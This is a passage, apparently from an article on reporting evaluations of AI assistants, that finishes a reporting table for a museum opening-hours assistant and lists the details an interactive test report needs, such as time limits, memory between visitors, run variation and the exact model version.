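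| Evidence about interaction | 65% with visitors; help with checking measured with outdated pages; ability to steer the search not measured |
| Scaffold | Full instructions, search engine and phone interface; only search varied |
| Context | Adults planning a visit, in English, with no staff to help |
| Scope | This model with this scaffold, for opening hours only |

The form allows "not measured" as an answer, which is more informative than a missing entry. A museum can still claim too much, but readers can easily see the mismatch if the first entry is "deployment" and the evidence comes only from complete questions.

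For an interactive test, Xuan and colleagues would add the details another tester needs to repeat it, such as the time limit, what the visitors read beforehand, whether the assistant kept any memory between visitors, and how much the results varied from run to run. The tester should also give the date and the exact model version. If the museum switches models, it will have to rerun the conditions, because the instruction to ask which museum a visitor means might have no effect on the new model. The instructions on checking, for example, worked for Claude but not for GPT-4o.
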